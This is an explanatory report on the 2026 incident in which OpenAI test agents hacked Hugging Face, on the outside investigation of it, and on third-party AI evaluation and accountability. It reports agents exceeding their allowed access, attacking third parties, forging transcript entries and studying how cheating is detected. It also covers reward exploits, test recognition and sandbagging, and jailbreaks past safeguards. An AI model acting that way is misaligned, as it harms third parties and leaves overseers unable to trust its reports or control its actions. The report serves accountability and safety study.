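In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps) that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face could see what the agents did on its own servers, but it urgently needed records that only OpenAI held, including the agents' instructions, their messages to each other and their written reasoning.

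### Who knew what, and when

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must attack a program through a specified flaw and submit a piece of text as proof of success. The company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Most of the dates below come from the technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission |
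| 27 June | After an alert, on-call staff trace similar activity to an ExploitGym run and advise that it need not stop |
| 5 July | After a second alert, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal system, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
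| 19 July | A third alert leads OpenAI to investigate another ExploitGym run |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its report, and METR and Redwood Research publish theirs |

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were the intruders. Three days later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials while responding to the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server. It had detected the attack without OpenAI's help, but the two companies had to compare records to explain it.

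Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier alerts as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' communication in early July and concedes that some signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

### What the outside investigators received

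On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. They explain their terms in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on its premises, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data, for a total of six days by 16 August. On the first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. A set chosen that way provides little evidence about agents that saw the message board and did not attack anyone. For the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main board. Altogether the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts,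 including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

METR took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general scope and terms of the work. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, citing intellectual property, while the private version has more than 100. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

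The agreement listed seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. The agreed period began on 26 June, although nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period as 7 to 13 July. Both periods exclude May, when OpenAI staff first noticed the behaviour, and 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The agreed period included the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, but the team did not judge how staff had handled them because the agreement excluded the effectiveness of safeguards and of OpenAI's investigation process.

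### What they could and could not establish

The investigators found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, used the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. To check whether their transcripts were complete, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked for the action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Even if they had traced every message, a sample of 100 could not have ruled out a gap of up to about 3%, by the arithmetic in the first section.

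This was a real check, because the investigators chose which messages to trace. But OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts, so the check could not detect anything missing from both. The investigators relied on OpenAI's statement that it had not redacted the transcripts, and they noticed no sign that it had.

Agents could also tamper with the records. They deliberately inserted false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. The team found only small, obvious trials but might have missed more skilful forgeries. By 19 July agents also had administrator access to the system that held the message board, and OpenAI did not copy the board's contents until 20 July. The investigators think it unlikely that agents had altered the messages by then, but they cannot rule it out.

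The investigators could not read so much text in six days, so they left most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It produced well over a thousand pages. It overlooked a large amount of data when preparing one chart, invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and described some malicious acts too charitably. The investigators saw no clear case of lying, but they are not confident that they would have caught one.

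They could not question the other model, an internal research prototype that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated it and blocked all access to it, even for its own researchers. That was a sensible precaution, but it meant nobody could test whether the model would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances.

### Two accounts of the same attack

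| Subject | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mainly the internal prototype, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved | About 95% and 5% of the agents |
| Damage | Agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories | Outside the agreed questions |
| Purpose | To find material that would help solve the test | Mainly to learn how the test was scored |
| Earlier warnings | Some could have led to a faster response | Not assessed |
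| Safeguards used in OpenAI's products | Would have detected the incident as unsafe | Outside the agreed questions, though filters on hacking requests would probably have blocked many of the actions |

The two reports agree on the main events but differ most on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets. According to METR, the agents had worked out within hours how to generate the correct answer to any task, but believed that an automatic check would fail them for obtaining it improperly. METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how that check worked. Hugging Face's logs could not have resolved this disagreement, because they don't record the agents' reasons for acting.

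For anyone who relies on test scores, a model that studies how testers detect cheating is a bigger problem than one that steals the answers to a single test, because it could produce false passes on many tests. In this case OpenAI had never installed the check that the agents expected, so an agent could have passed by submitting the generated answer. An estimated 30% to 40% of ExploitGym's target programs cannot be attacked in the intended way, so any pass on one of those would have been false.

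Commenters on the forum LessWrong disagreed about whether to call the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* independent. One argued that no other industry would call it that, because OpenAI could cut text and refuse access next time. This commenter wanted investigators to have powers like those of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the United States. Others replied that OpenAI had twice extended the team's access, and that even a limited outside report was much better than the company's account alone.

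The critics are right about the terms of the investigation. The investigators formed their own conclusions, but OpenAI set the dates, had to approve the questions and could edit the result. In OpenAI's defence, its own report disclosed the most damaging facts published that day, about alerts its staff had received weeks before the attack. It could have left them out, since the outside team had no mandate to investigate the alerts.

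### Slow to notice or slow to tell

Several other incidents came to light in 2026, weeks or months after they happened. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), Anthropic's cases arose from misconfigured tests. In Australia, an AI system accessed a portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed it | Gap |
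|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents' breach of Hugging Face | From 11 July | 21 July | 10 days |
| OpenAI agents' earlier use of message boards | Staff noticed about 26 May | 5 August, at a security conference | About 71 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | 10 September, to the government | 84 days |
| Anthropic's test incidents | From April | 30 July | 13 to 17 weeks for the earliest |
| Google's incident | May | Confirmed about 19 September | 16 to 20 weeks |

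Almost all of the ten-day gap in the Hugging Face case was a delay in detection. Eight days passed between the start of the attack and the alert of 19 July, and OpenAI took another day to make the connection. It told Hugging Face that same day and the public the next. By contrast, an OpenAI team had seen the earlier use of message boards ten weeks before the company described it in public. Part of that delay was internal, because the people who noticed the behaviour and the leaders who could have acted on it understood it differently.

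For the other three incidents, the dates alone do not show how much of the delay came before detection and how much came after. In the Medicare case, the company could have taken 83 days to notice and reported the next day, or noticed at once and waited 84 days to report. The Australian inquiry would need the company's internal alerts and messages to find out which.

Slow detection and slow reporting need different remedies. A reporting deadline can shorten the time a company takes to tell others, but if it runs from discovery, as California's 15 days do, it doesn't speed up detection. The date of discovery can also be disputed. If such a deadline had applied in the case of OpenAI's agents, it would have expired on 12 July, in the middle of the attack, if counted from the alert of 27 June, or on 4 August if counted from 20 July.

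Fast disclosure also has a drawback, because early reports contain mistakes and gaps. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. He defends such changes as long as the company dates them, so readers can see what it knew at each point.

### When one side holds the proof

In the *Science* article *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta credit for disclosing incidents of this kind, but argues that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. This is slightly overstated in the case of Hugging Face, which discovered the attack itself and held records that helped to confirm OpenAI's account. But Hugging Face is an unusually capable victim. A small business with poor logs might never notice an intruding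 agent, and if it did, it would have little to compare with the developer's version. Holz's claim about reproduction is stronger, since nobody can rerun the attack while the main model is inaccessible.

When a victim goes to court, a company may ask them to show why they need a record, which they could show only by seeing it. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* describes this circular demand, drawing mainly on criminal cases involving TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA. Defendants asked for its source code in 24 proceedings, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. One of the courts that ordered it, in New Jersey, had heard about a similar program whose code had become available only through an earlier court order. That code contained an undocumented design choice that tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt.

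The paper also suggests that a party that cannot examine a model's inner workings may learn as much from its logs, given enough computing power to analyse them. The METR investigation worked roughly this way, using transcripts and free computing power instead of access to the main model. It depended heavily on what OpenAI had recorded. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the team had to estimate them, and it could check its method against only 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

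The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in late July METR had asked developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's investigation. A routine log would let an investigator ask for specific records instead of relying on the company to know which ones matter.

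### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders more access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to accepting embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a developer with access to its operations. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, pledged to match the commitment.

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord has no legal force, and the Associated Press describes it as an agreement to "self-police". President Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee it. On 4 October he named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo. The appointment does not show whether any company is keeping its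 promise.

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make such access produce useful results. The Hugging Face investigation supports the title's distinction between access and evidence. By the end of their second visit, the investigators had used most of their time on the premises and were still working from transcripts that OpenAI had selected for signs of intrusion. The third visit was more productive because they had a broader set of records. An evaluator embedded for a year who sees only what the company selects could learn less than the METR team did in six days. The most important terms of access are whether evaluators may choose the records, follow a question beyond the agreed dates and publish what they find.

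Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection to the talk of auditing. In her view, companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and no settled methods exist for measuring that risk. Outsiders should therefore concentrate on producing evidence and publishing as much of it as possible. She expects three benefits:

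- Developers could learn about each other's safety practices in enough detail to copy and test them.
- Scientists outside the companies, who have less to gain from rapid progress, could take part in setting standards.
- Readers could judge whether an evaluator had done good work or had been too friendly to the company.

Cotra helped write the METR report and is defending its approach, though she writes in a personal capacity. Her argument is convincing for a claim such as "this model will not try to escape human control", which no auditor could currently check against an accepted standard, but less so for matters of fact. An auditor with access to OpenAI's records could establish who received the alert of 27 June and which safeguards were switched off that day, without waiting for the science to mature. The accord's auditors could start with such questions.

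### Reasons to keep some records private

Cotra accepts that evaluators cannot publish everything. Her team described its methods but withheld its code and the instructions it gave its AI analysts. The July transcripts are harder to publish because they contain working attack methods that would help anyone who wanted to repeat the intrusion. They may also contain stolen credentials and private data. OpenAI left one affected company unnamed in its report, and the investigators withheld the names of outside services not yet publicly linked to the incident. Developers also regard a model's raw reasoning as valuable to competitors.

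Privacy is a weaker reason to withhold these transcripts than it would be if the agents had been serving customers, because the transcripts came from tests. In the New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft, user privacy is one of the arguments against handing over logs. The same objection would be stronger in an incident involving a chatbot used by patients.

These are good reasons not to publish whole transcripts, but they do not apply to the dates of alerts, the number of agents, which safeguards were off, or the periods that an outside investigation excluded. OpenAI and METR released most of that information in August. Companies could show the rest to investigators under a confidentiality agreement, as long as the investigators choose what to examine. Companies could also copy the logs to a separate system as soon as an alert arrives, so that agents under investigation have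 less chance to alter them.

Even with confidential access, an investigator would have too much to read. A public agency could use another developer's model to avoid accepting OpenAI's free credits and using a participant in the attack as an analyst. It would then have to either send OpenAI's transcripts to a competitor or run a model with published weights on its own computers and accept whatever that model misses.

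## Independent findings and what companies did with them

In the earlier cases, users often had to rely on evidence that a developer had produced or selected. Outside testing removes that difficulty, but it protects people only if someone acts on the results. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, looks for public evidence that companies and governments have acted on such results. Stephen Casper wrote it with Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler. Casper also co-wrote two of the papers discussed in the section on disclosure laws, both arguing that regulators learn too little from developers, so he came to the subject with a known view.

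### How the study selected its findings

The researchers gathered 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings and then narrowed the set.

| Group | Findings | What put a finding in the group |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,120 | It concerned a frontier model |
| Adverse | 211 | It was an empirical result about an identifiable model or developer and pointed to a credible safety hazard |
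| Significant risk | 179 | It also met risk criteria that the researchers had set in advance |
| No qualifying response | 154 | The company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate mitigation |

The researchers used the developers' own published safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard, so a company cannot easily object that outsiders invented the standard. But those frameworks concentrate on severe dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Using them probably excluded findings about everyday errors, which matter to most deployers.

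Companies gave no qualifying response to 154 of the 179 significant-risk findings (86.0%). This share depends little on the risk criteria, which excluded only 32 of the 211 adverse findings. The share of all 211 without a response would be 73% if companies had answered all 32 excluded findings, and 88% if they had answered none.

### What counts as a response

The definition of a response matters much more. It required the company to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access, and to publicly document and explicitly attribute that change.

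Suppose a university team publishes a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and the company blocks it a month later. If the company announces the fix and credits the team, the finding counts as having a response. If it announces "improved safeguards" without mentioning the team, or fixes the problem silently, the finding counts among the 154. A finding that the company examined and reasonably rejected also counts among them.

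Companies therefore ignored at most 86% of the findings. If they had quietly fixed half of the 154, they would have acted on 102 of the 179 findings, or 57%, and the study would still report 86%. The study accordingly concludes that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify.

Companies may stay silent about a fix to avoid helping attackers, but they can confirm that they have dealt with a finding without explaining how. If they say nothing, a deployer that reads about a jailbreak cannot tell whether the version it uses is still vulnerable. The study provides stronger evidence of what users can find out than of what companies did.

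The collection also covers only published findings. It misses problems that evaluators reported privately, many of which companies may have fixed before release, and findings that companies kept from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes exit clauses that let a developer block publication, so that readers learn only that a review took place. By contrast, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR non-public information for its Frontier Risk Report and agreed that METR could publish without their approval, although the report omits some supporting context without marking each omission. Including the two kinds of missing findings would move the 86% in opposite directions, and nobody knows how many there are of either kind.

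There is little public evidence that governments acted either. The Belfer Center study documents some uptake in policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings (19%), and binding action for only one. For most of the period, officials had few binding powers. The European Commission, for example, could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, the month the collection ends.

### Three findings and the replies to them

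An outside review by METR appears to have changed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR examined the section on AI systems automating research and development, and first reviewed the report as it stood on 27 April. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) took account of changes it expected Anthropic to make, presumably in response to METR's comments. An appendix explains the main differences between the two reviews. METR also recommended improvements to Anthropic's surveys of how its staff use models, including larger samples and more detailed answer options. Correcting a risk report would probably not count as a mitigation under the Belfer definition, but it does help a regulator who relies on the report.

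Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute took 19 actions aimed at hacking third parties. They tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to deceive people. In August 2026, an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the tests used reduced safeguards and "conditions that do not reflect ordinary use". That reply objects to the tests without describing a mitigation, so on its own it would not count as a response under the Belfer definition, though OpenAI may have made changes since.

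OpenAI's objection is partly fair. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access, and a source told Axios that the two sides had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards, so the result is weak evidence about what ordinary customers would see. It is better evidence about the danger of the tests, since the July attack on Hugging Face also began in a test with safeguards switched off.

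The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, obtained the fullest set of replies. In covert tests in spring 2026, its investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, each in less than 12 hours. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators asked two of the chatbots for help planning a bombing and two for help planning an attack on the electrical grid. They combined the answers with outside sources and their own experience, and GAO judged the resulting plans largely viable.

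All four companies replied in writing, and GAO answered several of their points:

- Anthropic noted that the tests captured one moment, involved too few trials for statistical significance and could not rank the chatbots. GAO agreed.
- Anthropic also asked whether the chatbots gave any advantage over an ordinary internet search. GAO said that a controlled comparison would be useful but was outside the scope of its work.
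- OpenAI complained that the report did not consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the investigators' own. GAO pointed to its description of its methods and maintained that ChatGPT had supplied usable information.
- Google said that the tests used earlier models.

IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceXAI, which runs Grok, said they had strengthened their protections since the tests. OpenAI said it had sent the requests behind 325 of the responses to its newer GPT-6 Astra model, which generally refused more of them or offered safer alternatives. This came closest to showing that a problem had been reduced, but OpenAI ran the check itself. Repeating old requests also doesn't show how the new model would respond to an attacker who adapts to its refusals.

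GAO's investigators could not always tell whether a company's action was a deliberate response. Two companies deleted parts of the investigators' chat histories, and GAO could not determine whether this was a safety measure or an error. Researchers who work from public documents, without GAO's direct contact with the companies, will misclassify some cases too.

### Who pays for outside tests

Congress funds GAO, and GAO tested products that anyone can use, so it needed no developer's permission. Few evaluators are as independent. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) matched every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations. Outsiders ran the rest, about two per system card.

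The same outside evaluators appear in several developers' system cards, and some receive money from developers they help to evaluate. A small group of philanthropic, corporate and government funders supports most of this work. The concentration is significantly greater than chance would produce, but some concentration is expected because no funder chooses recipients at random. The map of these relationships omits anything that evaluators and funders do not disclose. It covers only what developers cite, so it provides little information about tests like GAO's.

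Concentrated funding creates risks even if no funder interferes. If a large donor changes its priorities, several evaluators may have to cut staff at the same time. Evaluators with the same donor may also focus on the same dangers, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it looks.

Developers can influence evaluators without paying them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but in a disclosure quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, it acknowledges that subsidised computing power and access to unreleased models give it a reason to keep relations "cordial". It also shares a research centre with some AI company employees, and some of its staff have close personal relationships with people who work at such companies. METR says it has recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy.

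In September, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote its tools to companies. According to NPR, the two firms' press releases did not address the possible conflict of interest.

Companies can also influence an evaluation by limiting the time allowed for it. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, five business days with GPT-6 Astra before release. SecureBio received four and had to narrow its assessment. Under a voluntary standard that SecureBio follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator that complains too strongly may lose access to the next model.

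None of this shows that evaluators soften their findings. The funding study maps relationships and does not compare the results of funded and unfunded evaluators. Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, is one small counter-example. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Gray Swan is releasing 12 benchmarks developed with Nvidia. Yet in Gray Swan's own public tests, which it says it funds independently, an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable to malicious instructions hidden in the material it processed, with attackers succeeding 94.3% of the time. Readers can weigh such a tie only if the evaluator discloses it, and Staufer and colleagues found that few reports do.

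### Pooled and public funding

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what a large listed company pays its financial auditor. An independent non-profit would run the fund and decide who qualifies as an assessor. Assessors would rotate between companies after a set period and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

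The proposal draws on the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from the company and overlooked signs of fraud. Koivula and Tlaie also cite research on financial auditing in which such incentives biased findings in management's favour. Under a pooled fund, one unhappy company could not dismiss its assessor or withhold the fee.

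But all the contributors share an interest in lenient testing, and under a voluntary scheme they could reduce their payments together. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, to convene the fund's founders, which would give the industry influence over its design. A pooled fund also would not have given SecureBio its fifth day. Rotation will be difficult too, because the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide, according to NPR. Robin Bloomfield, who took part in the outside review of DeepMind's safety case, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

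Publicly funded evaluators don't depend on developers' money, but a government can cut their budget or discourage unwelcome findings. Public funding doesn't guarantee access either. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) notes that safety testing depends on companies choosing to cooperate. Researchers without a government's standing may also risk losing their accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer then offered comprehensive protection for outside testers, and proposed a legal safe harbour for those acting in good faith. One of the companies in GAO's investigation suspended an investigator's account after the tests ended. This did GAO little harm, but a similar suspension could end an academic's study.

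Insurers are another possible source of money. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that they cannot price catastrophic AI risk without trusted outside assessments, which gives them a reason to want them. Koivula and Tlaie are more cautious, pointing out that AI risks, unlike car accidents, may be global, and that premiums will reward careful developers only if the law makes developers liable for harm.

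### When an outside test is wrong

Developers object that independence does not make a test valid. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says outside assessments can complement internal safety work but not replace it. It adds that few organisations can do rigorous, secure assessments, that their methods vary in quality, and that their results are hard to compare without technical standards. According to the report, developers engage assessors when they expect a useful result. The report asks assessors for recommendations that can inform developers' decisions, but it does not require developers to respond to them.

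OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) is more specific about what can go wrong. Much depends on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test.

| Problem | Usual effect on the measured ability |
|---|---|
| The harness is too simple or the computing budget too small | Too low |
| The model refuses tasks it could do | Too low |
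| The model deliberately underperforms because it recognises a test | Too low |
| A task is impossible or unfairly scored | Too low |
| The model exploits a flaw in the scoring | Too high |
| The model has seen the answers or can look them up | Too high |

How a test is run and scored can change its results substantially. When the AI Security Institute raised the budget in a hacking test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after reviewers excluded successes that came from exploiting the scoring.

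OpenAI has an interest in casting doubt on unfavourable results, but four of the six problems make a model look less capable than it is, so they give more reason to doubt a reassuring test than an alarming one. If an outsider with a weak harness and a small budget still gets a model to do something dangerous, a better test would probably find more. The other two problems inflate scores and can produce false alarms, so a company can fairly raise them. Tests of safeguards should be judged separately, because a tester with far more resources than a realistic attacker can exaggerate the danger.

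The playbook praises one adverse finding. Experts at the AI Security Institute found an attack on GPT-5.5 that worked on all the malicious hacking requests OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI uses this finding to show how thorough a test should be and does not mention a fix. The playbook is about test design, so the omission does not suggest that OpenAI did nothing, but a deployer would have to look elsewhere to learn whether the attack still works.

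OpenAI says it now shares advice on drawing out a model's full ability and gives some evaluators its models' written reasoning. It also asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes sense if customers use Codex, but it also gives OpenAI some influence over the evaluators' methods. A pilot by AVERI, the auditing institute led by Miles Brundage, separates developer and evaluator more strictly, which keeps the developer from training a model on the test questions. Google staff wrote in a post, quoted in MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

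Evaluators often criticize their own methods as much as the companies do. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to know whether results hold outside a test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who co-wrote several of the audits discussed earlier, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems well, and that each added layer of tools or agents makes the results less certain. Redwood Research argues in a post that current assessments of whether models have harmful tendencies are less reliable than developers claim. It notes that METR's Frontier Risk Report relies on similar reliability claims, though METR is less certain of them.

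Models' growing ability to recognise tests makes this worse. When the evaluator Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform, the model still answered correctly, but in 52% of those samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected a test of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). Good behaviour in a suspected test is weaker evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect one.

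Mallen nevertheless thinks there is strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, who chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, says evaluation results are among the best available evidence about models' safety. Their doubts are a reason to let companies contest a finding, provided someone records and judges the objection, as GAO did.

### What makes companies answer in other industries

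The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up. US practice in those industries provides an example of each.

| Mechanism | Example from another industry | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Federal inspectors may enter food and drug plants | Mostly by agreement with the developer, though the European Commission can demand it |
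| Response | A nuclear operator that receives a notice of violation must normally explain in writing the cause and the corrective steps | No general duty to answer an outside finding |
| Remediation | A carmaker must repair a safety defect free of charge | Mostly left to the developer, though the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
| Verification | The US audit regulator inspects audit firms, and publishes criticisms of their quality controls if they fail to fix them within 12 months | No general duty to let anyone retest after a fix |
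| Follow-up | The National Transportation Safety Board keeps a public record of the response to each of its recommendations | No official register of findings and responses |

The comparison is slightly unfair to AI companies because most of the bodies in the table have legal authority, while many of the study's 449 reports came from academics and private organisations. A university chemist who finds lead in baby food cannot order a recall either, but can take the result to the Food and Drug Administration, which can test the product and order a recall if the company refuses to act. An evaluator who finds a dangerous flaw in an AI model has no US agency with comparable powers to turn to. This helps explain why only one of the 211 adverse findings led to binding action.

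Lawmakers could require AI developers to respond to findings from qualified evaluators, even without a regulator that has the power to ban models. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot enforce its recommendations, but the Secretary of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those addressed to the department and give reasons for rejecting any. The same rule could apply to AI developers, with confidential replies where publication would help attackers. The workload would be modest, since the 211 adverse findings came to about five a month across all developers.

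*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a more demanding procedure. A company would document what it did about a finding and why, and send the record to the evaluator and to a body that oversees evaluators. The evaluator would then retest the system to check that the correction works where people use it and has not caused related problems. Deployers would receive the findings relevant to their use but not the developer's trade secrets. A hospital, for example, could learn whether a reported flaw affects the version it uses, which is seldom clear from the public record.

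*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* argues that such procedures let companies proceed until someone else proves a system dangerous, when the companies should have to prove it safe. Drug regulation places that burden on the manufacturer, and a duty to answer findings would not shift it to AI companies. But evaluators acknowledge that their tests cannot establish that a frontier model is safe, so requiring such proof today would block most new models. Whether that is acceptable depends on how likely and severe one thinks the harm would be, and on the value of the blocked models.
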